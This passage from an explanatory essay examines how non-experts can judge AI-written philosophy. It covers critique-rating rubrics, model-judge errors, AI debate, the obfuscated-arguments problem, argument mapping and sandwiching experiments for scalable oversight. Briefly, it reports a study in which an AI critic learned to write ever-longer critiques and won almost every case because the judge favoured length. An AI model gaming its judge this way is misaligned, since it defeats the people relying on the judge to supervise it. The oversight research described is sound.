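Still, chance probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the gap moved in the same direction and by similar amounts in both intervals. Smooth prose alone doesn't explain the scores either, because GPT-3.5 already wrote smoothly and the judges scored it well below the professors.

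### Moving standards or missing qualities

The study's two versions explain the conflict between scores and interviews differently. The 2025 preprint, which has eight authors, attributes much of the conflict to the scoring. It suggests that even standards designed by experts may fail to capture what the participants valued in the interviews, such as authentic thought, commitment to values and a willingness to question the premises. The 2026 workshop version has four authors, three of them from the preprint. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* that this version puts more of the blame on the philosophers, who did not update their beliefs about AI as its performance improved.

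Weinberg offers a blunter version of the second explanation, that the philosophers were defensively moving the goalposts. He also quotes the workshop version's kinder account, in which the study prompted participants to reconsider which parts of philosophy are irreducibly human. He suspects both are partly true.

The scoring sheet helps to decide between these explanations. It covered a willingness to question premises, which the preprint lists among the qualities that the scores may have missed. The description of a 5 for philosophical depth includes powerfully challenging "the foundations of the question itself", and the AI beat the professors on depth, 4.1 to 3.7. The AI also scored slightly higher on originality. On these two qualities, what the participants said in the interviews differed from the scores they gave without knowing the author, which fits the idea of moving standards.

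Other complaints fit the idea of missing qualities. The blind test used single written answers, so it couldn't show how well a model responds when someone presses an objection, which is where the free-will argument had gone wrong. In Ye and colleagues' 2024 interviews, several philosophers said that they could easily talk models of that time into contradicting themselves, and that the models' corrections were superficially convincing but didn't deal with the problem. Short answers also hide faults that appear only in longer work, and sixty pages leave much more room for them. Strohmaier, who is optimistic about AI in philosophy, describes reviewing an AI-written computer science paper that inflated negligible details and left important information to the appendices.

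Other qualities, such as having suffered or meaning what one says, can't be shown in any text. They may matter a great deal to the purpose of philosophy, but they matter less to the officer, who wants to know whether an argument for moving her budget is any good.

A further experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Before seeing any answers, the sceptics would write down how the missing quality would show in an answer, and the researchers would add it to the scoring sheet. If the AI still scored higher on that quality in a blind rating, the sceptics would have to accept the result or admit that the quality doesn't show in the writing. The officer can do something similar with her own panel by asking the judges, before they read anything, what they expect an AI report to get wrong. She should also let them put objections to the system and read its replies.

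### A competition for AI-written essays

A larger panel is judging the first AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, philosophers at the National University of Singapore. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, they want to gauge AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community". Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any topic by October 31, 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though the rules allowed some human guidance, and entrants also had to submit a report explaining how they produced the essays. The organisers named twelve judges in their announcement and promised more. They include David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, who has defended the view that effects on the far future matter most. The top three essays will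 win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 will go to creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

If the judges admire the winning essay, that will be good evidence that AI systems can produce philosophy that leading specialists respect, at least with some human help. If they find even the best entries poor, that may mostly reflect the entrants' methods and the models available in October. The competition can't show how AI compares with human philosophers, because the judges aren't rating human essays too. They also know that AI wrote most of every essay, so any bias for or against AI writing will affect all the entries.

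The winning essay also won't be typical of the model's work. Suppose a model writes an excellent essay 1% of the time. An entrant who generates 300 essays has a 95% chance of getting at least one that is excellent, while the officer, who asked for one report, had a 1% chance. The entrant still has to recognise an excellent essay among the 300, and someone with philosophical training will do that much better than an accountant.

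This makes the methodology reports at least as useful to her as the essays. If the best entries came from people who read hundreds of drafts and knew which to keep, the prize partly rewards their judgment, which she doesn't have. If the winners used an automatic procedure, such as having models criticise and rank one another's drafts, she could run it on her own question. The judges' individual scores would also be valuable if the organisers publish them as they stood before discussion. With a dozen specialists' ratings of the same AI-written essays, anyone could calculate *r* for this kind of work instead of guessing that it is 0.3.

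## Rating single arguments against a rubric

Members of a panel that has to give one score to a sixty-page report may disagree because they care about different parts of it. The officer could ask a narrower question by showing them the report's main argument and one objection to it, then asking how good the objection is. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset around this kind of question because they think judges who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on how good an objection is.

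The judges need to see what the objection is answering, though. For example, the objection "Our donors gave this money for clinics" is nearly worthless against a plan that uses only unrestricted funds.

### What is in the dataset

Each entry contains a *position*, either a single claim or a long essay, and a *critique*, a short objection to it. The 2025 version has 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Most positions come from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and some from students' coursework.

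Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, and Cooper and colleagues picked many of these to be difficult. They had models write a large number of critiques, asked their best model judges to rate them all, and kept some of those the judges disagreed on most. They also kept some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not the judges were right.

Six people supplied 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper gave 946 of them, or 65%, and Caspar Oesterheld gave 211. A short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. According to the team's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, some critiques took more than half an hour. The raters couldn't see who or what had written a critique, except in an early period.

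### The seven scores

The raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Item | What the rater judges | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | The position would collapse |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | It says nothing false |
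| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means | The meaning is clear and reasonably precise |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument | All of it is filler |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point | It makes one point only |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | It refutes the position and is well made |

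Centrality multiplied by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone objects that the officer's report uses an old figure for the cost of a clinic visit. The objection is certainly right, so its strength is 1, but the new figure barely changes the comparison, so its centrality is perhaps 0.02 and the product is also 0.02. Someone else objects that never existing harms nobody. If 80% of the report's expected benefit comes from people who would otherwise never live, the centrality is 0.8. Philosophers dispute the objection, so a rater might put its strength at 0.5, for a product of 0.4. The second objection refutes twenty times as much of the position, but an accountant may prefer the first because she can prove it.

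The split between centrality and strength is often arbitrary. One position in the dataset is that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, is good because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. One critique is that someone who likes A and B and hates C has a reason to leave B off her ballot if C is bound to lose. Cooper gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. Another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products of their scores are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both rated the critique 0.35 overall. The team therefore compares only the products.

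Some of the rubric's other rules might surprise a novice. An appeal to authority adds nothing to strength, so "most philosophers reject this" scores 0 unless the critique also gives their reasons. A general complaint that the position lacks support adds little. Adding a false argument to a good critique lowers its correctness but usually not its strength, since the good argument still works. If the position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

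### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that purely factual premises can't establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset tries to show that they can:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises seem to be factual. The first is about what a woman believes, and the second is about how accurate her beliefs are.

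Critique 1 is the objection that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, though probably the first objection many readers would think of. The premise only reports a belief, so someone who thinks that nobody has moral duties can still accept it. Three raters gave the critique a centrality of 1, because the position would fail if its first premise were a moral claim. But they rated its strength between 0 and 0.10, and the critique overall between 0 and 0.05.

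Critique 3 is that the second premise contains a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that we ought to do something, we ought to do it. Nobody could establish that by checking facts alone. The same three raters scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

The two critiques start with almost the same words, and their only technical term is "valid". The officer could read both easily and still prefer the wrong one because it is shorter.

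Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, made that mistake about critique 1. It gave the critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. It noted that the premise describes a belief, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues say this was one of its largest errors on the dataset, and fairly typical of how models failed, because it reached a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Models reasoned more thoroughly when the instructions included rated examples, which prevented some of these failures but not all.

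The officer can use the astronomer's trick herself. When an objection depends on what someone believes or says, she can substitute a silly belief and see whether the objection still seems to work.

### Putting a number on the mistake

To compare two sets of ratings, the team adds up the differences between them, giving some items more weight than others:

*loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue*

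Each term on the right stands for the size of the gap between the two ratings. Identical ratings give a loss of 0, and the largest possible loss is 1. If the human rater gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the loss is half the gap in clarity plus half the gap in the overall score, because the other scores mean little when the rater can't understand the critique.

For critique 1, the comparison between Opus 4 and Cooper looks like this:

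| Item | Cooper | Opus 4 | Gap | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The other three items | same | same | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 0.73 |

Oesterheld's ratings of the same critique have a loss of only 0.02 against Cooper's. The third rater's, by Linh Chi Nguyen (not the Nguyen who wrote about cognitive islands), have a loss of 0.045.

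Opus 4 really made one mistake here, rating the objection as successful, and the formula counts it three times. That seems reasonable, because readers most need to know whether an objection works. But it means that a judge gets little credit for being good at spotting filler and vagueness.

### How closely people agreed

Three of the other raters each scored more than 100 critiques that Cooper also rated. The table shows each rater's average loss against Cooper's first ratings, and the average loss on the same critiques for GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests.

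| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three people's ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, although the margins of error for Kastner and GPT-5 overlap slightly. The three people's losses still aren't small. A loss of 0.15 is about what you would get if one person rated an objection 0.5 overall and another rated it 0.7, with similar gaps in centrality × strength and in correctness.

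### What discussion changed

To learn where such differences come from, the team had four people rate 52 critiques of 19 positions. A fifth person rated 43 of the critiques and a sixth rated 23. All six worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours across two meetings, and further in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the texts, not merely because others disagreed.

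The standard here is the average of everyone's final ratings. The raters' average losses against it ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. The comparison slightly favors the humans, since each person's own final rating is part of the average.

Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's. Rechecking reduced her loss against the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, roughly three-quarters of the way to the level that everyone reached after the discussion. She could consult the best model judges while rechecking, but felt that they added little.

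This matters to anyone paying for the work, because six people meeting for seven or eight hours use more than 40 hours of expert time, or nearly an hour per critique. The officer could instead ask each member of her panel to put the ratings away for a few days and then do them again, which would cost far less and avoid the danger that a forceful member persuades the others. Cooper's recheck is some evidence that the group didn't simply talk itself into agreement, because she moved towards its final view before the group had met. That evidence is weaker if she then persuaded the others, because the final view would also have moved towards hers.

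Most of the large disagreements arose because raters had read the position or the critique differently, or had different ideas about how much detail an objection needs before it refutes anything. Large gaps in correctness scores often arose because someone had misjudged what share of the statements were true, and these were easy to fix. It was harder to rate AI-written critiques that made a good point and then added an example which suggested that the model hadn't understood it. The raters had to decide whether to give credit for a point that the model may have made by accident.

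Raters also have to decide whether to score an argument as it stands or to take known objections into account, a problem that bears directly on the grant report. One position in the dataset argues that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique replies that choosing the embryo harms nobody, since the child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this reply convincing at first, but philosophers have developed strong objections to the theories behind it. The raters tried to balance the two ways of scoring and didn't always agree on where the balance lay. The officer's panel would face the same difficulty with the objection that never existing harms nobody, so she should tell the judges which way to score it, or ask for both scores.

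After the discussion, most of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Three remained large, and in one of these the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

The second case was about an intuition. The position is that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only the actions of others can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so according to the critique, it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The four raters' overall scores were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

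In the third, the position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have taken that into account, in which case they would learn nothing new from the critique. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

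In both cases, the two raters who disagreed most have a loss of about 0.40, which is more than half the size of Opus 4's error about Aunt Dahlia. Rereading, even many times, is unlikely to remove this loss.

In the same test, raters who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This directly supports the main idea and is what Cooper and colleagues predicted, but it is a single case.

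### Newer models

The paper is dated September 2025 but was only posted in July 2026, and its model scores are out of date. Some newer scores use a second measure, based only on how a model ranks critiques of the same position. If the model ranks two critiques in the opposite order to the human, its loss is the difference between the human's two ratings. If it rates them equally, its loss is half that difference. Swapping two critiques that Cooper rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, while swapping critiques 1 and 3 about Aunt Dahlia gives a loss of 1.

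In 2025, random ratings had an average loss of 0.173 on this measure, compared with 0.099 for Opus 4 and 0.080 for GPT-5. In the newer *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a loss of 0.050. That test was small and may have used different critiques, so the comparison only roughly shows how much models have improved.

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper and colleagues now combine it with a logical consistency test and a decision theory test in a single index. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the index, with 73.6 points against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The critique ratings make up 60% of the index, and models' scores on that part were still well below its separate ceiling. The team loosely expected models to start reaching that ceiling about a year later.

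As Epoch AI explains, a model's score on this part is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is 85 because the human ratings contain noise that even a perfect judge couldn't predict. If that noise is random, a perfect judge's correlation with the ratings is the square root of their reliability, so a ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72. That is more than twice the 0.34 found for a single journal referee in the peer-review studies.

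Some of that difference probably comes from the clear question and the detailed rubric. Some must also come from the material, since the critiques range from worthless to devastating, which makes many comparisons easy. The raters also know one another.

### Would other judges agree?

Four of the six raters are among the paper's five authors. They work on similar problems, discussed their disagreements, and may share opinions about what makes a good argument. Shared opinions count as agreement in reliability figures, as the panel calculation showed for fluent prose. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ with other raters.

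In the Aunt Dahlia case, a defender of the position could answer critique 3 by saying that the second premise just describes how accurate someone's beliefs are, whatever they are about. The three raters scored the critique at or near 1, which leaves almost no room for that answer. They may well be right, but three people with similar training could also have overlooked the same thing, and their agreement wouldn't reveal it.

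Outsiders can't easily check, because the team decides who gets access to the data. The announcement called the first version "half-baked", but also very high in quality for an AI dataset. The obvious test would be to give the 52 critiques to philosophers who have never worked with the team, including some who dislike its usual views, and see whether their ratings come as close.

Earlier datasets mostly had the opposite problem, with many raters but thin arguments. From 2016 onwards, researchers asked crowd workers to compare arguments or give each one a single score, and the arguments were often only a sentence or two long. The *Webis Argument Quality Corpus 2020* (2020) has separate scores for the logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality of 1,271 arguments, derived from about 42,000 pairwise comparisons. *Rubric Reliability and Annotation of Content and Argument in Source-Based Argument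 Essays* (Gao, Driban and colleagues) found that a carefully designed rubric for students' essays was highly reliable. But having many raters doesn't guarantee variety. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of argument-quality datasets, found that the raters lacked social and demographic diversity and that the datasets' makers often say little about who the raters were.

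Three studies from 2026 used other people and other questions, and two of them found much less agreement.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of AI-written legal arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, when chance alone would have produced about 90. Agreement this close to chance is compatible with some skill. If each graduate independently picked the truly more persuasive argument two-thirds of the time, we would expect both to be right on 4/9 of the pairs and both wrong on 1/9, so they would agree on 5/9, or 100 out of 180. Two arguments for the same side are often close in quality, so even good judges will disagree about them. The graduates were also predicting what would persuade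 someone else, which isn't the same as judging whether an argument is good.

The two graduates and the model judges all rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall. But the model judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, and neither graduate did. The model judges' ratings apparently depended on something that the graduates didn't consider important.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compares how 12 open-weight models and human judges assess the logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality of arguments. The models chose the better argument in each pair, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength. The chance that one argument beats another is its share of their combined strength, so an argument with strength 3 should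 beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Some models agreed only weakly with Llama-70B, another of the 12, yet matched the human judgments about as well as it did. Ocampo and colleagues take this to suggest that different models pick up different aspects of argument quality.

In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) studied students on a Swedish university course who asked a language model to argue for a thesis, such as that humans are born with a capacity for language, and then wrote counterarguments of at least 300 words. Two fellow students, a teacher and six models scored 35 of these from 1 to 5 on focus, logic, content, style, correctness and references. Agreement between people and models was 0.33 for every model but one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adewumi and colleagues conclude that AI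 assessments generally align with human ones, but agreement of 0.33 is weak support for that conclusion.

Their rubric may explain part of the result. Under "correctness", judges had to say whether the student's position was correct, which brings back the dispute about conclusions that Cooper and colleagues try to avoid. For "content", the models were told to look for at least 300 words, while the students were told only to look for enough content. A judge can follow such a rubric faithfully and still learn little about whether a counterargument refutes its target.

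Adding items to a rubric doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) had a model judge compare arguments about moral dilemmas on fifteen qualities from an older scheme, including whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. These are sensible questions, but deciding whether the premises are sufficient is most of the work of evaluating an argument, and a judge who misreads the argument will get that wrong too.

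These studies suggest that the kind of agreement Cooper's team achieved depends on trained raters, precise definitions and plenty of time. They don't refute the idea that people can agree about objections, because they used different texts, different measures and mostly less demanding procedures.

### Recognising the machine

The ratings may also partly reflect style. Although the raters didn't see the sources, they could often tell when a language model had written a critique. Model-written critiques in the dataset are weak more often than others, while the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognising who wrote each critique, without following the arguments. Recognising the source could also have influenced the human raters, since an expert who has read many poor AI critiques may expect the next one to be poor and read it less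 carefully.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests the first worry. Before any training, a small open model called Qwen 3.6-27B scored 29% of the worthless critiques written by models at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of those written by people. So it overrated worthless critiques more often when they were AI-written. Part of the gap may exist because the dataset's makers deliberately kept some critiques that model judges overrated.

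The researchers then trained Qwen on the experts' ratings. On new critiques, the trained model no longer gave any worthless one 0.9 or more, and it closed about half the gap in ranking loss with Opus 4.8. It still outperformed the untrained version when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the improvement can't come only from memorising the training examples' wording. A cue that survives rewording, such as the order of a critique's points, could also contribute.

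This doesn't show whether the human raters were biased. To find out, someone could have a model reword strong human critiques in its own style without changing their content, mix them with the originals, and give the two versions of each critique to different experts. If the reworded versions scored lower, the difference would measure the experts' bias. The officer could include one such pair in her panel's reading.

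### From good objections to a true conclusion

Even if the officer had perfect ratings of every objection to her report, she would still have to work out what to decide from them.

The rubric seems to offer a way to calculate how much a critique should lower a reader's confidence in a position. If the critique's centrality times its strength is 0.3, a reader who had fully accepted the position should cut her confidence by 30%. Three separate objections, each with a product of 0.3, would leave her with 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. But if the three are versions of one objection, she should cut her confidence only once, to 70%. She can't tell from the ratings whether the objections are separate, because the raters judge each critique on its own. The ratings also don't cover arguments for the position that its author left out. And the calculation assumes she had found the report completely convincing,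 which may not be true.

The ratings also cover only the objections the panel is given. If the officer gives her panel only the six that the report answers, all six may get low scores, but those scores, however precise, would show only that the report withstands the objections its AI author picked. She should collect objections from people who want the plan to fail.

The rule about authority creates another gap. It makes sense for experts judging an argument, because the number of people who reject a premise gives them no reason to think it false. But if the officer learns that most specialists in population ethics reject a premise, she has some evidence against it, even if she can't follow any of their reasons. An objection that says only this would score 0 for strength, though it might be more useful to her than anything else she reads.

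So she shouldn't add up the ratings to get a verdict, but she can use them to decide which objections her board should spend time on. She could give five philosophers the ten-line version of the argument and a dozen objections from her own list, the clinics' staff and another AI system. They would score each objection for centrality and strength, then do it again a week later. Suppose centrality times strength is near 0 in everyone's scores for the outdated cost figure, while for the objection about people who never exist it is 0.2 for two judges and 0.7 for the other three. The board can ignore the first objection. It now knows that most of its budget depends on the second, which careful readers judge differently, and it can ask for a version of the plan that would still be worth funding if the three are right.

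## Giving judges AI help and testing whether it works

The officer can't hire five philosophers for every report she receives, and even a panel won't check every step in sixty pages. AI can help with the checking. A model can list flaws for her to check, argue against another model while she judges, or map the argument so she can inspect its parts one at a time. But each method also gives her more AI-written text that she could misjudge, so she needs to test whether it improves her verdicts.

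### Asking for critiques

The simplest method is to ask a model for critiques:

1. Give it the report without saying who wrote it or what you think of it.
2. Ask for the few most serious flaws, with the sentence each one concerns and the reason it is a flaw.
3. Check every alleged flaw against the report.
4. Base your verdict on the flaws that survive, and send the ones you can't check to a specialist.

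Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it, so a model's critiques can help someone with less expertise than the model. The officer might need hours to notice that "catastrophe" means different things on pages 8 and 31, but if a model points this out, she can confirm it in two minutes. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people reviewing summaries spotted about 50% more flaws when they could read a model's critiques.

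Models also invent flaws, which makes step 3 the most important. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested what happens when judges skip it. A strong model answered programming or logic problems, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the same judge also worked without the critic, hearing only from the model that gave the answer. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

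In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked them much less often after receiving a critique, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but the two conditions make sense for people too. The officer can easily find a critic that knows more philosophy than she does, but she will find it harder to check what the critic says.

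In these experiments, letting the two sides rebut each other had no measurable effect on the verdicts, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less work.

The critiques should also be short. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle points.

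### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more adversarial method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, each replies to the other, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, which would give honest debaters an advantage.

The best-known early success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters could read a story and quote from it, while the judges answered questions about the story without seeing it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

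However, those judges mainly lacked access to a text, while the officer has all sixty pages but lacks the training to assess them. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team tested debate on tasks where weaker model judges could see everything the debaters saw. Debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judges answer directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to the officer's situation. They recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, and arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge in the main debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges'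 accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, each judge questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, true or false. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%. The debate group's percentages correspond to 92 judges, so the margin of error around 57.6% is about 10 points. That group also started lower than the other, which left it more room to improve. Another group read a debate and later discussed it. It went from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion itself changed almost nothing.

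The judges did have some sense of when they were right. Of those who had read a debate, 61% were correct overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. If a debate leaves the officer unsure, she has a good reason to ask a specialist.

Debate may also help people who are already right keep their answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on people with mainstream or sceptical views. It reports that judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

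These questions have factual answers, and a debater can often win by supplying a fact the judge didn't know. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their task was simple in structure and didn't require long chains of reasoning. No missing fact would settle whether it is bad for happy people never to exist. A debate on that question could still show the officer which premise the two sides dispute, but one side might win only because it argued more skillfully.

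### Errors that neither side can find

Suppose a debater presents an argument with 100 steps, each of which looks 99% certain. If errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument probably contains an error even though no single step looks doubtful.

The other debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still not know which step is wrong. If one of 100 steps is false and she challenges five at random, she has a 5% chance of picking it. If she misses it, the judge sees her attack five good steps, and she loses. The judge can't side with her just because she says there must be an error somewhere, since a debater can say that about any long argument, including a sound one.

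Researchers call this the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described it in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A sixty-page report full of estimates can have the same problem even if the system that wrote it made every estimate honestly.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a partial solution called *prover–estimator debate*. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and a second model estimates the probability that each one is true. The first model then tries to show that one of these estimates is wrong. The second model can defend a low probability for the whole argument without locating the false step.

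Their theory assumes that very small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. But the conclusion of the officer's report would change if the grants cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, and no debater could show her which number is right.

### Mapping the argument

An argument map at least shows her where such a number matters. The philosophers Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing Pensatura, a system that builds a large record of this kind. Clay (2026) explains in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us (guest post)* that they want to provide "philosophy on demand" quickly enough to inform important decisions. Their working prototype currently covers philosophical questions about AI research.

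Each argument in Pensatura's record has premises, a conclusion, and a separate *support claim* about how the premises together support the conclusion. The support claim can have its own reasons and objections. The record also keeps rival interpretations of a source and distinguishes what an author argued from later improvements.

The officer could make a small map of her own report in the same way:

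1. Write down the premises and conclusion of each argument.
2. Write the support claim as a separate line, such as "Lines 1 to 3 together are enough to establish line 4."
3. Attach each objection to the premise or support claim it attacks.
4. Check the parts separately. When one fails, mark every conclusion that depends on it.

The objection that the foundation has made promises to its clinics applies to the support claim, not to lines 1 to 3. In ordinary prose, the system could appear to answer it by defending line 1 again at length. On a map, she would see that this reply is attached to line 1 instead of the support claim.

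Pensatura uses Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, to check formalized arguments. This answers only part of what the officer wants to know.

| Question about the map | Can Lean settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does this proof establish the conclusion from the formal premises? | Yes |
| Does this proof show that two formal premises contradict each other? | Yes |
| Does a formal premise mean the same as the English sentence? | No |
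| Is a moral premise true? | No |
| Has the map left out a strong objection? | No |

The third question is easy to overlook. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes this match in meaning as the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee.

Line 1 of the grant argument shows how this could go wrong. It could be translated as the claim that, among people who will exist whatever we do, a person's date of birth doesn't affect how much her welfare counts. It could also be translated as the claim that outcomes are better the more total welfare they contain, whenever it occurs and whoever enjoys it. The second translation implies that adding happy people makes the world better, which is the disputed premise the report needs. Lean would accept a correct proof from the second translation. But the officer reads only the English sentence, so she might think she had agreed only to the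 first.

She should therefore ask someone who hasn't seen the original sentence to translate each formal premise back into plain English. If the translation differs from the original, the proof may be about a different claim. She could also ask two AI systems to map the report separately and compare the premises they list. A premise that appears on only one map deserves a closer look, though both systems may miss the same premise.

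### Comparing helped novices with experts

The usual test of such help is *sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name comes from the model's position between novices, who know less than it does about the task, and experts, who know more. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measurement as the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when they supervise a model. A simple version has four steps:

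1. Choose questions that experts can answer reliably and novices can't.
2. Have one group of novices answer alone and another answer with AI help.
3. Record what the model answers by itself.
4. Compare all three sets of answers with the experts'.

The third step is easy to forget, and it changes how the results look. Suppose novices score 55% alone and 71% with help, while experts score 90%. The help has closed 46% of the gap (16 of 35 points). But if the model alone scores 75%, the novices would have closed 57% of the gap by copying its answers.

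These figures are real, except for the experts' 90%. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model, which they were told was usually but not always right. After questioning it, they were right 71% of the time, up from about 55%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not clearly better overall.

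In a second study, 106 freelancers each assessed a model's answers to 48 questions and could research each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. This group scored 73% and the group without suggestions scored 74%, although experts thought at least one suggestion for each wrong answer was likely to lead in a useful direction. Both groups grew more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

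An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had seemed more promising, because people working with a model beat both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that part of the result may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. That strategy is sensible, but it won't help the officer on questions she knows nothing about.

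Sandwiching is also less reliable in philosophy because it treats experts' answers as the standard, and experts may disagree or share a mistake on conceptual questions. The test works best on questions that philosophers agree about, such as what a theory implies in a particular case. If AI help brings non-philosophers close to philosophers on these questions, it has made them better at following arguments, but this doesn't show that either group is right about the far future.

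### Planting errors

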